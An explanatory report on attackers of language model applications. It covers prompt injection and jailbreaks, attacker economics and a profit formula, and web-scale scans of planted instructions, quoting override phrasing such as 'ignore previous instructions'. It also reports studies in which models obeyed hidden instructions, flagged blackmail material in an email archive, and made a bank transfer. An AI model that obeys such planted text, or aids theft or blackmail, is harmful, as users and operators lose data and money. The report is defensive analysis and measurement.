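# Who attacks deployed language model applications, and why

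## What is a language model application, and who might attack one?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. A language model application is a product built around such a model, such as a support chatbot on a shop's website, an assistant that sorts and answers mail, or a tool that writes and runs code. Usually one company, the developer (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), trains the model, and another, the operator, builds the product and offers it to users. If the operator connects the model to tools that let it send mail, browse the web, run code or pay for things, the application is an agent.

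Anyone who can get text into the model's input can try to change what the model does. That includes the user, the author of a web page or email it reads, and a job applicant whose CV it scores. Most of these people have no reason to try, and those who do vary widely in their goals and resources.

### How an application builds a prompt

At each step, the model receives one long text, the prompt, which the application's software assembles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, describes a typical prompt as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI. Developer messages come from whoever built the application, which this report calls the operator. User messages come from the person typing, assistant messages from the model itself, and tool messages from programs the model has called, such as a web search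 or a mailbox. The application sets these labels, and the model cannot alter them.

The labels also rank messages by authority, with OpenAI's own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, the operator's instructions and the user's requests. Tool output and quoted text have no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranked message tells it to follow them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "principals" (Anthropic, operators and users) and "conversational inputs" such as documents and search results. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that the instructions are there but not simply carry them out.

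These are descriptions of how a model should behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match them. Unfinished training is only part of the problem. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Software can prevent that attack by passing the visitor's input to the database separately, in a form the database never interprets as a command. The same separation can't be built into a language model, which does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts what comes next from the text so far. David C concludes that nobody may ever fully eliminate the vulnerability.

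Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) support this. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several models, using passages that were identical except for their labels, so the classifiers could learn only the trace that a label leaves inside the model. When they applied the classifiers to text whose style and label disagreed, the results followed the style, so a passage that sounded like a user registered as user text even under a tool label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

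A model is more likely to break an instruction when more of the conversation separates it from a later, conflicting one. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, told a Gemma model to answer only in English and later asked it for French. The model kept to the rule 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came in between, but never when there were eight. Yet when asked whether the two instructions conflicted, the same model answered correctly almost every time. The researchers therefore added a second pass in which the model checks for conflicts or reviews its own draft. On GPT-5.3, the best version cut violations by 86% against fixed attacks, but only by 45% against attacks that adapt to the defence.

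### One mail assistant, four cases

Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant that can read their inboxes and send email. The firm instructs the assistant to tell outsiders nothing about unreleased products. An employee asks for a summary of the morning's email. The application combines the firm's instruction with the employee's request and sends both to the model, which outputs a call to read the mailbox. The application fetches the messages, adds them to the text and runs the model again. The model then outputs a summary, which the employee reads.

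One of those messages is from a stranger who asks when the next product will come out. When summarizing the mail, the assistant only has to report the question. If the employee had asked it to answer new mail, the same question would have been a request to act on, and one that conflicts with the firm's rule. Kariyappa and Suh use a nearly identical case to show that whether a message is data or an instruction depends on what the user has asked for. A filter that removed every request from incoming mail would also remove the ones the user wants answered.

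In a direct prompt injection, the employee is the attacker. He or she types something meant to override the firm's instructions, perhaps to read them or to get the assistant to do something the firm has forbidden, and the firm bears the harm. The obstacles are the model's training to rank the operator above the user, any hard limits the firm has built into the software, and the employee's own name on the account. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists logging, bans and identity checks among the defences, and these work best against people who could lose their jobs. The employee also has little to gain, because the assistant opens only mail that the employee can already open. A public chatbot that can grant refunds is a better target.

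An indirect prompt injection comes from someone with no account. An outsider sends an employee a message containing text aimed at the assistant, such as an instruction to forward recent invoices, and waits for the employee to make a request that leads the assistant to open it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the user is now the victim, and add that a single poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it. For the attack to work, the model must treat the text as an instruction, the assistant must have a tool for forwarding mail, and the firm must let it use that tool without asking. If the attack fails, the sender will often not learn which of these conditions was missing. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop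 to those of whichever party supplied the text it is processing. This is a strong defence, but an assistant that can't send mail while reading a stranger's message loses much of what people want it for.

A jailbreak gets the model to break the developer's safety rules, which apply regardless of what the operator wants. The employee, or someone who has broken into the employee's account, asks for something like working malware and words the request to avoid a refusal. The people harmed are outside the conversation. The defenses are refusal training, classifiers that scan requests and answers, and the developer's power to close the account.

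Writers disagree about how "prompt injection" differs from "jailbreaking". Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complained that people often use it to mean jailbreaking. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as successive steps, since an attacker who plants an email may first have to get an instruction into the prompt and then overcome the model's refusal to carry it out. A workable test is whether the attacker is breaking the operator's rules, as in a direct injection, or the developer's, as in a jailbreak.

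### Victims inside and outside the application

The label "AI attack" covers at least three activities with different victims. The most straightforward is attacking the application to harm its users or operator, as the sender of the invoice email does.

Misusing a model to harm third parties is different from attacking the application. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write lies to pensioners may be a paying customer for whom the product works as expected. NIST puts this in its own category, "misuse enablement", alongside the usual attacker goals of disrupting a system, corrupting its output and extracting its secrets.

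Stolen access, also called LLMjacking, means using a model through someone else's account, key or exposed server. The victim is whoever pays the bill. An attacker can do this with just a leaked key, without manipulating any prompt.

One scheme can combine stolen access and misuse. A gang might buy a stolen key, jailbreak the model it gives access to, and use the output on people who have never used a chatbot. This involves no indirect injection, and counting it as one would mislead an operator about where to spend money, since a model that resists planted instructions perfectly will still run for anyone with a valid key.

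### Attacker profiles

Security taxonomies mostly sort attackers by access. NIST separates "query access", the ability to send prompts to the model, from "resource control", the ability to change something the model will later read. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish seven types of attacker, from a user who can only send prompts to an insider with access to logs and settings. They observe that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, grades planted instructions by intent, from pranks and protests against scraping (lowest) to the destruction of data (highest).

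None of these schemes describes an attacker's budget or fear of arrest, though both matter for predicting behaviour. The entries for them in the following table are rough judgements.

| Attacker | Motive | Budget | Access | Fear of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users and pranksters | Amusement, curiosity, annoyance at scrapers | An evening | Their own account or web page | Low; at worst a closed account |
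| Customers, applicants and marketers | A refund, an interview, a better recommendation | Hours for an individual, a marketing budget for a firm | Chat window, CV, product page | Moderate; their name is on the claim, the CV or the site |
| Thieves | Money, or data they can sell | Whatever the expected haul will repay | Mail, web pages and code that agents read | Moderate; low across some borders |
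| Sellers of stolen access | Resale of model use that others pay for | Small | Leaked keys, hijacked accounts, exposed servers | Much as for thieves |
| Criminals who use models as tools | Cheaper or better fraud, malware and extortion | The price of a subscription or a stolen account | The same chat window as anyone else | Moderate; the developer may keep logs and can ban them |
| States | Intelligence, sabotage, influence | Large; salaried teams and months of time | Nearly all routes, including suppliers | Low for staff at home; governments weigh exposure and retaliation |
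| Extremists | Propaganda, recruitment, violence | Usually small | Public chatbots, downloadable models | Penalties are severe, but some do not care |
| Security researchers | Publication, bounties, reputation, sales | Weeks of skilled, paid time | Test accounts, often with the owner's consent | High; they stay within the law and disclosure rules |

People can move between rows, and a bored user who finds that a chatbot grants refunds may become a dishonest customer the same day. People in different rows still tend to behave differently. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts an early case in which a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by typing one line. The student had nothing to sell afterwards. Thieves need much more than that, although *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August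 that criminals were developing tools to use against agents.

Researchers need careful treatment here because they produce much of what the public hears about these attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Researchers are rewarded for finding new and severe attacks. They need only one success in a test mailbox, and they don't have to make money from it or avoid the police. A thief, by contrast, would readily use an old, uninteresting method if it worked on enough strangers.

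### Why the worst case is a poor forecast

Security engineers often assume that an attacker can do anything, which is sound practice when designing a system. David C tells operators to assume that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker could with direct access to the application's tools. NIST warns that tests can miss weaknesses that people with more time, money or luck would find.

The assumption that every application is open to manipulation and attackers can do anything predicts real attacks poorly, since it implies that agents everywhere should be losing money and data daily. Unit 42 described a gap between the severe attacks researchers had demonstrated and the "limited, opportunistic manipulation" seen in practice, such as hidden pleas in CVs and attempts to promote websites. The group thinks attackers are now attempting more serious attacks, and reported hidden text meant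 to get a scam advert past an AI reviewer. It knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed system.

The all-powerful attacker combines a state's budget, a spammer's reach, a researcher's skill and a fanatic's indifference to prison, but real attackers have only one or two of these. Suppose a flaw in the mail assistant lets a stranger's message trigger the forwarding of other mail. A prankster would never see the victim's reaction. A marketer wants the assistant to recommend a product and has no use for forwarded invoices. A thief will be interested only if the forwarded mail can be turned into money, in enough mailboxes to justify the work. An intelligence service might spend months on the same flaw to read a single minister's mail. The flaw could therefore produce no victims, one victim or thousands, and a test that shows only that it exists doesn't show which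 of these to expect.

However, low numbers today are weak evidence about later years. Attacks on databases through web forms were first described in the 1990s but, according to David C, peaked only around 2010, when many websites used databases and few of their owners had protected them. Language models are now entering ordinary software in the same way, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches if operators don't design for this weakness.

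## How do attackers decide whether an attack is worth the effort?

Anyone who finds the flaw in the mail assistant has to weigh the possible gain against the work, the expense and the risk of arrest. Economists have described offenders this way since Gary Becker published *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* in 1968. In Becker's model, people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and money. If Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment expressed in money, the offence is worth Y − p × f to someone indifferent to risk. For example, a fraud might bring in $1,000 and carry a 2% chance of a punishment the offender would pay $20,000 to avoid. The expected penalty is $400, which leaves $600, so someone who could earn $700 honestly in the same hours would do better not to commit the fraud.

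Attackers differ so much in what they risk that the same fraud can be worthwhile for one and not for another. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) assumes that internet attackers face a negligible risk of arrest, so that only costs deter them. This assumption fits a thief abroad better than a dishonest job applicant. If it is even roughly right for thieves, the main questions are what an attack costs, how often it works and how the attacker gets paid.

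### What 350 million spam emails earned

Criminals don't publish their accounts, so direct measurements are rare. One of the best is in *Spamalytics*, in which Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied how many people buy what spam advertises. To avoid sending any spam of their own, they tapped into a campaign already running.

The campaign used Storm, a botnet, which is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's owners sent orders from a few master servers to intermediate machines, called proxies, which passed them to the infected computers that mailed the spam. The researchers let Storm infect eight machines in their laboratory. These machines served as proxies, and the researchers rewrote some of the orders passing through them so that the emails linked to a copy of Storm's online pharmacy instead of the original. The copy worked like the original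 until checkout, when the visitor got an error message. The team counted each attempt to check out as a sale and excluded visits by web crawlers and other security researchers.

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the infected computers received instructions to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails through these proxies. Mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Their purchases would have totaled $2,731.88, or about $100 a day. The researchers estimated that they were seeing 1.5% of the botnet, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign at about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 a day counting only the periods when it was active. If Storm had kept the campaign active all year, it would have brought in roughly $3.5 million, about half of which would probably have gone to the business that ran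 the shop and supplied the drugs.

Spam delivery then sold for a little under $80 per million emails, so an outsider would have paid more than $25,000 to send messages that brought in less than $3,000. The emails kept coming anyway, and Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. The owners would then have paid only to build and maintain the botnet, which the researchers estimate cost the wages of two or three good programmers. If so, the campaign was reasonably profitable for them.

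These figures are based on 28 attempted purchases, none of which the researchers could confirm with a valid card, and they warn strongly against using their rate for other campaigns. Even in their own study, two other Storm campaigns, which used fake electronic postcards to get people to install a program, succeeded roughly 50 to 70 times as often as the pharmacy, at about one in 265,000 emails and one in 178,000.

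### Scalable and targeted attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) uses the pharmacy figures to compare scalable and targeted attacks. In a scalable attack, such as spam, each extra victim costs close to nothing. A targeted attack needs new effort for each victim, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. If the spam campaign exactly broke even, it cost $2,800. For the same money, a targeted attacker who spends an hour on each person at the US minimum wage can reach 386 people. The spammer sends about 900,000 times as many messages.

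To match the spammer's income, the targeted attacker must succeed more often, take more from each victim, or both. A higher success rate alone is not enough. In one experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for personalised ones, a 4.5-fold improvement, but the spammer reaches 900,000 times as many people. By Herley's arithmetic, the spammer would profit from the same improvement only if personalising added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email, which rules out any human involvement.

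The remaining option is to take more from each victim. Targeted attackers need a population in which a few people are worth far more than everyone else, and a way to identify those people. Wealth meets the first condition, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. The firm's finance director might therefore receive a message written specially for the mail assistant, while most of the staff would receive only messages sent to everybody. Herley argues that so many careless people come to no harm because they are not worth an hour of an attacker's time.

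Competition also hurts a targeted attacker who goes after the same goods as spammers. Mass attacks produce stolen passwords and hijacked computers in bulk, which lowers their price, while the targeted attacker's labor costs as much as before.

### Why many workable attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that an attack on millions of people at once has to pay on average across all of them. They therefore consider it misleading to apply the common security rule that a system is only as strong as its weakest link to such attacks, though the rule makes sense for someone facing a single determined enemy. For example, knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts it opened were worth.

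Herley expressed this as a condition in the 2012 paper. Let d be the share of people who would yield money if attacked, G the net gain from each of them and C the cost of an attempt. Attacking everyone is profitable only if d is greater than C / (G + C). If one person in a hundred would yield money, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. Spam costs so little to send that this hardly matters. The condition is much more important for a fraudster who promises a share of a stolen fortune, because the first email is nearly free but everyone who answers it takes up hours of correspondence.

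An attacker who can't profitably attack everyone has to choose targets, and will sometimes choose wrongly. Herley works through the case of an attacker who can tell a promising target from a hopeless one 90% of the time when shown one of each, and whose gain from a successful attack is nine times the cost of an attack. The most profitable strategy reaches 82% of promising targets if they make up one person in ten, but only 34% if they make up one in a hundred, because reaching more would waste too much effort on hopeless ones. A tenfold drop in promising targets therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. Better selection would help, but an attacker needs many victims to learn who falls for a rare fraud.

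Herley uses his model to explain why scammers say they are from Nigeria. In one online collection of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, although the country was already well known for this fraud. A more believable story would draw more replies, but many would come from people who would catch on after days of correspondence and never pay. An absurd story puts those people off at the start. This explanation fits the emails well, but Herley deduced it from the model and did not test it on scammers.

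An attacker with little money can go broke even on an attack that is profitable on average. If each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, an attacker with $10,000 has a 60% chance of spending all of it before the first success. The attacker can't tell from those failures alone whether they were bad luck or the attack will never work.

### Why attackers keep using old methods

Attackers also have to put work into developing a new method before it earns them anything. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) models attackers who avoid this work whenever an existing method still brings in enough. The model was tested on records from the security company Symantec of attacks against more than a million real computers. For any one version of a program, a single vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks. An exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability,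 typically lasted two years before another replaced it. The pace of new exploits tracked how often the software changed, not how long the vulnerability had been known.

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) models an attacker who chooses when to invest in a new exploit. A new exploit has a large fixed cost, while the old one keeps earning from everyone who hasn't updated, so the attacker does better to wait until enough of those people have updated. The model predicts that mass attackers will use one vulnerability per software version and will be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues checked these predictions against two million attack signatures. The data come from Symantec's software, which can record only attacks it recognises, so they may undercount the newest exploits. This bias could account for some of the delay, but it is less likely to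 explain why attackers left so many well-known vulnerabilities alone.

Language model applications may not follow the same pattern closely. A new payload, the text of an injected instruction, can be much quicker to write than a conventional exploit, so attackers might change methods more often. But operators of online services can replace a model for all users at once. If a payload doesn't work on the new model, attackers cannot keep using it against users who are slow to update.

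### Getting paid

After an attack works technically, the attacker still has to cash out, which means turning the stolen data, access or influence into money. Thieves have stolen millions of banking passwords, but Herley points out that they need mules to empty the accounts. Mules are people who pass stolen money through their own accounts, and someone has to recruit and manage them.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to restore if disrupted. They gathered nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, followed them to shops selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and made more than 100 purchases to see which companies handled each stage. For one order of tablets, the web address came from a Russian registrar and the site ran on a machine in Brazil. The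 payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the package arrived from Chennai ten days later.

Most of these suppliers were easy to replace. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Banks were harder to replace. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam that advertised them. The researchers did not buy from every site, but assumed that sites in the same sales programme shared a bank, which held for nearly all their purchases. Opening an account with another bank took days or weeks, and few banks wanted the business. When the team placed more orders over the next four months, only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American card issuers refuse payments to the few banks involved, which would cut off the income from spam without the need to block any emails.

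### The profit formula

These findings can be combined in one formula. Call each message, page or file that an attacker plants a placement. The attacker makes N placements at a cost of c each. A placement can work only when a model reads it in suitable circumstances. For the mail assistant, this means opening the message in response to an employee's request while it has a tool for forwarding mail. Let a be the average number of suitable readings per placement, and s the chance that the model follows the attacker's instructions in any one of those readings.

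The attacker may earn nothing even when the model obeys. The firm may ask the employee to approve outgoing mail, a filter may catch it, or the thief may find no use for the invoices. Let q be the chance that the action gets past every other check and the attacker cashes out, and V the value of one success. A placement then produces a × s × q successes on average, worth a × s × q × V. Subtracting c gives the expected profit per placement, and multiplying by N gives the total. The attacker must still subtract the fixed cost F of finding a payload that works and setting up the operation, and the expected penalty P, which is Becker's p × f.

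profit = N × (a × s × q × V − c) − F − P

Setting the profit to zero and solving for s gives the break-even success rate, the share of suitable readings at which the model must obey for the attack to cover its costs:

break-even s = (c + (F + P) / N) / (a × q × V)

If the result is greater than 1, the attack loses money even against a model that always obeys. Herley's condition for attacking everyone is the special case with one reading per placement, no fixed cost and no penalty, where s × q must exceed c / V. Herley's G is V minus the cost of the attempt, so c / V is the same as C / (G + C).

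The pharmacy campaign shows how the formula works, with a human reader in place of the model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Storm's pharmacy campaign |
|---|---|---|
| N | Placements | 347.6 million emails |
| a | Suitable readings per placement | 0.24 (the share that mail servers accepted) |
| s | Chance that the reader obeys | 1 in 7,860 (visits to the site) |
| q | Chance that the action ends in cash-out | 1 in 376 (visitors who tried to buy) |
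| V | Value of one success | $97.57 |
| c | Cost per placement | $0.00008, at the market price of spam |
| F and P | Fixed cost and expected penalty | Unknown, taken as zero |

With these values, the break-even s is 0.13%, or about 1 in 770. The observed s was a tenth of that, so a customer paying the market price would have lost money. Many of the accepted emails went into spam folders, so the true a is lower and the true s is higher, but the two errors cancel out when a and s are multiplied.

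As N grows, the fixed cost is spread over more placements and the break-even rate falls towards c / (a × q × V). For a scalable attack, c is tiny, so the attack can be worthwhile even if the model nearly always refuses. For a targeted attack, c is hours of work, so the attack is worthwhile only if V is high. Because a, s, q and V multiply, cutting any one of them by 90% cuts the attacker's income by 90%. A developer can reduce one of these quantities by training the model to resist attacks, and an operator can do so by requiring approval for risky actions. The success rates that Ye and colleagues measured in their agent experiments correspond roughly to s, but without the other quantities they don't show whether an attack is worth the effort.

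Several quantities that the formula treats as fixed can change. V falls when many thieves sell the same goods. P can rise with N, because a large campaign attracts more police attention. A second reading of the same mailbox may find nothing new to steal, so a should count only readings that offer a new gain. When a developer trains a model to resist a payload, s drops and the attacker has to spend part of F again. For attackers who want something other than money, V stands for whatever a success is worth to them.

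### When tailoring becomes cheap

Attackers have so far had to choose between a crude, scalable attack on millions and a careful, targeted attack on a few, because targeting takes human attention. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models will remove this division. Like the formula above, the paper's model multiplies profit per victim by the number of victims, then subtracts the cost of finding and building the exploit. A program that can read a stranger's files and work out what they are worth would let attackers target millions of people carefully. It could also search for flaws in obscure software that no human attacker would find worth examining.

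The researchers tried this on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, but nearly a third of its hits were false alarms. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5% false alarms, for $60 to $100. The researchers then gave a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each employee's complete email and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. Without further help, it identified a trader who was having an affair with a colleague, which an attacker could use for blackmail. Processing everyone's email this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least tens of dollars per employee.

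In another test, a model examined 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each, for a total of $270. It reported flaws in 54, of which 19 were real and three serious. The researchers judged that this was not yet profitable, because a serious flaw in a program with so few users is worth little and they had to check every report by hand. They also had a model operate a bank's website from inside a customer's session and transfer $500. The transfer took 11 clicks and seven text entries and cost about $3. The real bank would have stopped the theft, because it requires a second confirmation for payments to new recipients.

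These prices date from May 2025, and Carlini and colleagues expected them to fall. They noted that one small model was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 had been, at less than a hundredth of the price. Models have improved a lot since then, so their finding that some of these attacks were not yet profitable is weak evidence about whether they are profitable at the end of 2026.

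Cheaper tailoring changes c and V in the formula. Herley's targeted attacker spent $2,800 on 386 hours of work. The same money would buy about 930 attempts at $3 each, or more than 90,000 at three cents each. That is still far from 350 million, but each fall in price makes a tailored attack worthwhile against less wealthy people. The other terms change less, because the bank's second confirmation lowers q whether a person or a program is clicking, and the attacker still needs a mule to move the stolen money.

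The two lines of work also differ on how much mistakes matter. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a model wrongly sees an opportunity in 10% of cases, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. Herley's analysis implies that false leads can make an attack unprofitable if each one takes up human time and real victims are rare. Both can be right, depending on whether a person or a model follows up the leads. If a model can also correspond with everyone who answers a scam email, a false lead costs very little, and the scammer no longer has much reason to scare off sceptics.

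Carlini's attackers pay for the models they use, but an attacker who hijacks a mail assistant with a planted instruction would run the victim's model at the victim's expense. In principle, a thief could send the same text to a million people and have each assistant look for the most valuable information in that person's mail. Each message would cost about as much to send as spam, but the haul would be closer to that of a targeted attack. However, the thief would then hold thousands of different secrets, and each might need its own buyer or blackmail letter.

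## What instructions have been planted on web pages, and by whom?

The public web is the easiest place to look for indirect prompt injections, because anyone can download large parts of it and search for text addressed to a model. Researchers who did this found thousands of planted instructions. Site owners wrote most of them, often to annoy or keep out the companies that collect their pages. Very few of the instructions could have earned anyone money.

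### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (named servers). The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, many of them variations on "ignore previous instructions". They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, which find servers by network address instead of by following links.

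Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as real injections, so two reviewers sorted the 31,206 matches, inspecting similar ones in groups, and kept those that functioned as instructions to a model. That left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Common Crawl, the better guide to how common injections are, contained 9,676 of these pages, or about one in every 124,000 of its pages searched.

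Most of the wording was copied. The injections fell into 363 templates, and 54 of those covered 95% of cases. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost exactly once on each, so it probably came from a shared server setup rather than from separate decisions for each host.

The researchers also labelled the injections by aim. Some have several aims, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

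| Aim | Typical instruction | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Output random numbers or endless repetition | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | Do not train on this text or reuse this profile | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Bot detection | Include a set phrase in the reply, which exposes an automated visitor | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 121 |
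| Reputation manipulation | Recommend this product, or treat this page as the authority | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data exfiltration | Reveal hidden instructions or secret keys | 13 | 10 |

The 13 attempts to steal data therefore made up less than 0.1% of the total. Nine were requests for only the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives the model, and four were for secrets such as access keys. One of the 13 was a request for an email containing the model's prompt data and a limerick about cheese. Another 157 injections, classified as disruption, contained commands to delete files or database tables.

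Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but their figures imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts carried both kinds of text. One example tells the model to return random numbers, then declares that any company training on the page gives up its intellectual property. Whoever wrote it was probably angry about scraping and not trying to profit from the disruption.

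Site operators placed 78% of the injections. Another 20% were in material that outsiders had supplied to a site, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in comments and other user posts. Comments would be an easy way for a thief to reach the readers of somebody else's popular page, so the low share suggests that few thieves were trying this. We can infer less about crime from the 78%, because it would include any injections that fraudsters placed on their own websites.

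Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most visited sites than on obscure ones, which limits how many models will read them. Of the pages with injections that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already carried one then. Their age doesn't show that they worked, since leaving a line on a page takes no effort.

### How often models obeyed

An application has to convert a web page to text before a model can read it, and this step can remove the signs that something was hidden. Text extraction programs typically keep a page's words and ignore its styling, so words that a browser would hide look the same as the rest. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, most of them invisible to a person. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary text. A human visitor saw that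 the service cost £52, but the model also read an instruction to tell the user it was free.

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 differently worded injections from their collection, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total. They then read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

| Format given to the model | Obeyed | Failed with an error |
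|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, with its structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including technical headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers attribute the difference to markup, which can show a model that a sentence is inside a comment or styled to be invisible. Plain text lacks that evidence. Errors complicate the comparison because source code and raw responses were often too long for a model to process, so it had no chance to follow the injection. Counting only the trials that produced an answer raises the compliance rates for these two formats to roughly 1.4% and 0.3%. The snapshot gives the cleanest comparison because it produced few errors, and its compliance rate was still less than a third of the rate for plain text.

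Small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, obeyed the planted instructions in 8.0% of plain-text trials, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the larger and closed models. Two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, pointed out the injection in a quarter of their 800 trials across all formats and obeyed it in only five. In six trials, a model warned about the planted text but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

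These rates are rough estimates of s in the profit formula, the chance that a model follows the instruction when it reads the text. Rates of 1% to 4% are far higher than the response to Storm's spam, where only one in 7,860 delivered emails led to a visit to the pharmacy. Planting an instruction costs almost nothing, so 1% could be plenty if the model's response were worth something to the person who planted it, but random numbers are worth nothing to that person.

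The trials also tested only summaries by models without tools, and most of the instructions were crude. Better-written instructions might work more often, and a request to send money might work less often. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a small test of finished products in June 2026. The testers gave each assistant a page about earbuds that contained hidden instructions and asked an innocent shopping question. One of the twelve obeyed the instructions, and three warned the user. Twelve assistants are too few to give a reliable rate, but the test shows that at least one consumer product was still vulnerable to a simple attack.

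### Google's scan

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes a similar search by its threat intelligence teams. They searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then judged whether each match was out of place in its document, and people reviewed the remaining matches.

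The results fell into similar groups. Many of the instructions were pranks, such as invisible text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some page authors wanted AI summaries to include useful context, which Google considered benign, and others wanted assistants to promote their business. One promotional text was so elaborate that it seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Several sites tried to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that streams endless text to make them waste resources or give up.

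The malicious instructions were attempts to steal data or wipe the user's computer. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It thought the commands to wipe computers were unlikely to succeed. Researchers had published much more advanced ways of extracting data in 2025, but Google found little sign of them on the web and concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized" this research at scale. Allodi and colleagues similarly found that attackers are slow to adopt new methods, but attackers who use the advanced methods may also avoid the phrases Google searched for.

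The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the scan's most often repeated number, but it is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the underlying counts. The rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The category also includes experiments and vandalism, so its growth may have little to do with profit-seeking criminals. Google expects more and better attacks because, it says, agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper. Both reasons are plausible, but three months of growth in an unknown number of mostly amateurish pages adds little evidence for them.

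### Unit 42 and the advertisement for military glasses

Unit 42 used telemetry, the records that a security company's systems collect, instead of a public archive. Nonsense output was still the most common aim, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of cases were attempts to destroy data, compared with about 1% in the Common Crawl study. Unit 42 found 37.8% of its injections in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of theirs as visible to a person. Unit 42 did not say how many pages its percentages are based on, so they can't show how common these injections are.

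Unit 42's severity scale puts pranks at the bottom. Attempts to sway a hiring decision or a review are medium, and scams, phishing and unauthorised payments are high. The top grade, critical, covers destroying data, leaking secrets and trying to crash servers. The grades reflect the harm an instruction would do if it worked, not how likely it is to work. An unexplained line telling AI readers to delete their database is therefore critical, as is a personal website whose footer asks for a company's contact details. An operator who counted critical cases to judge the danger from criminals would include many people who had no criminal plan.

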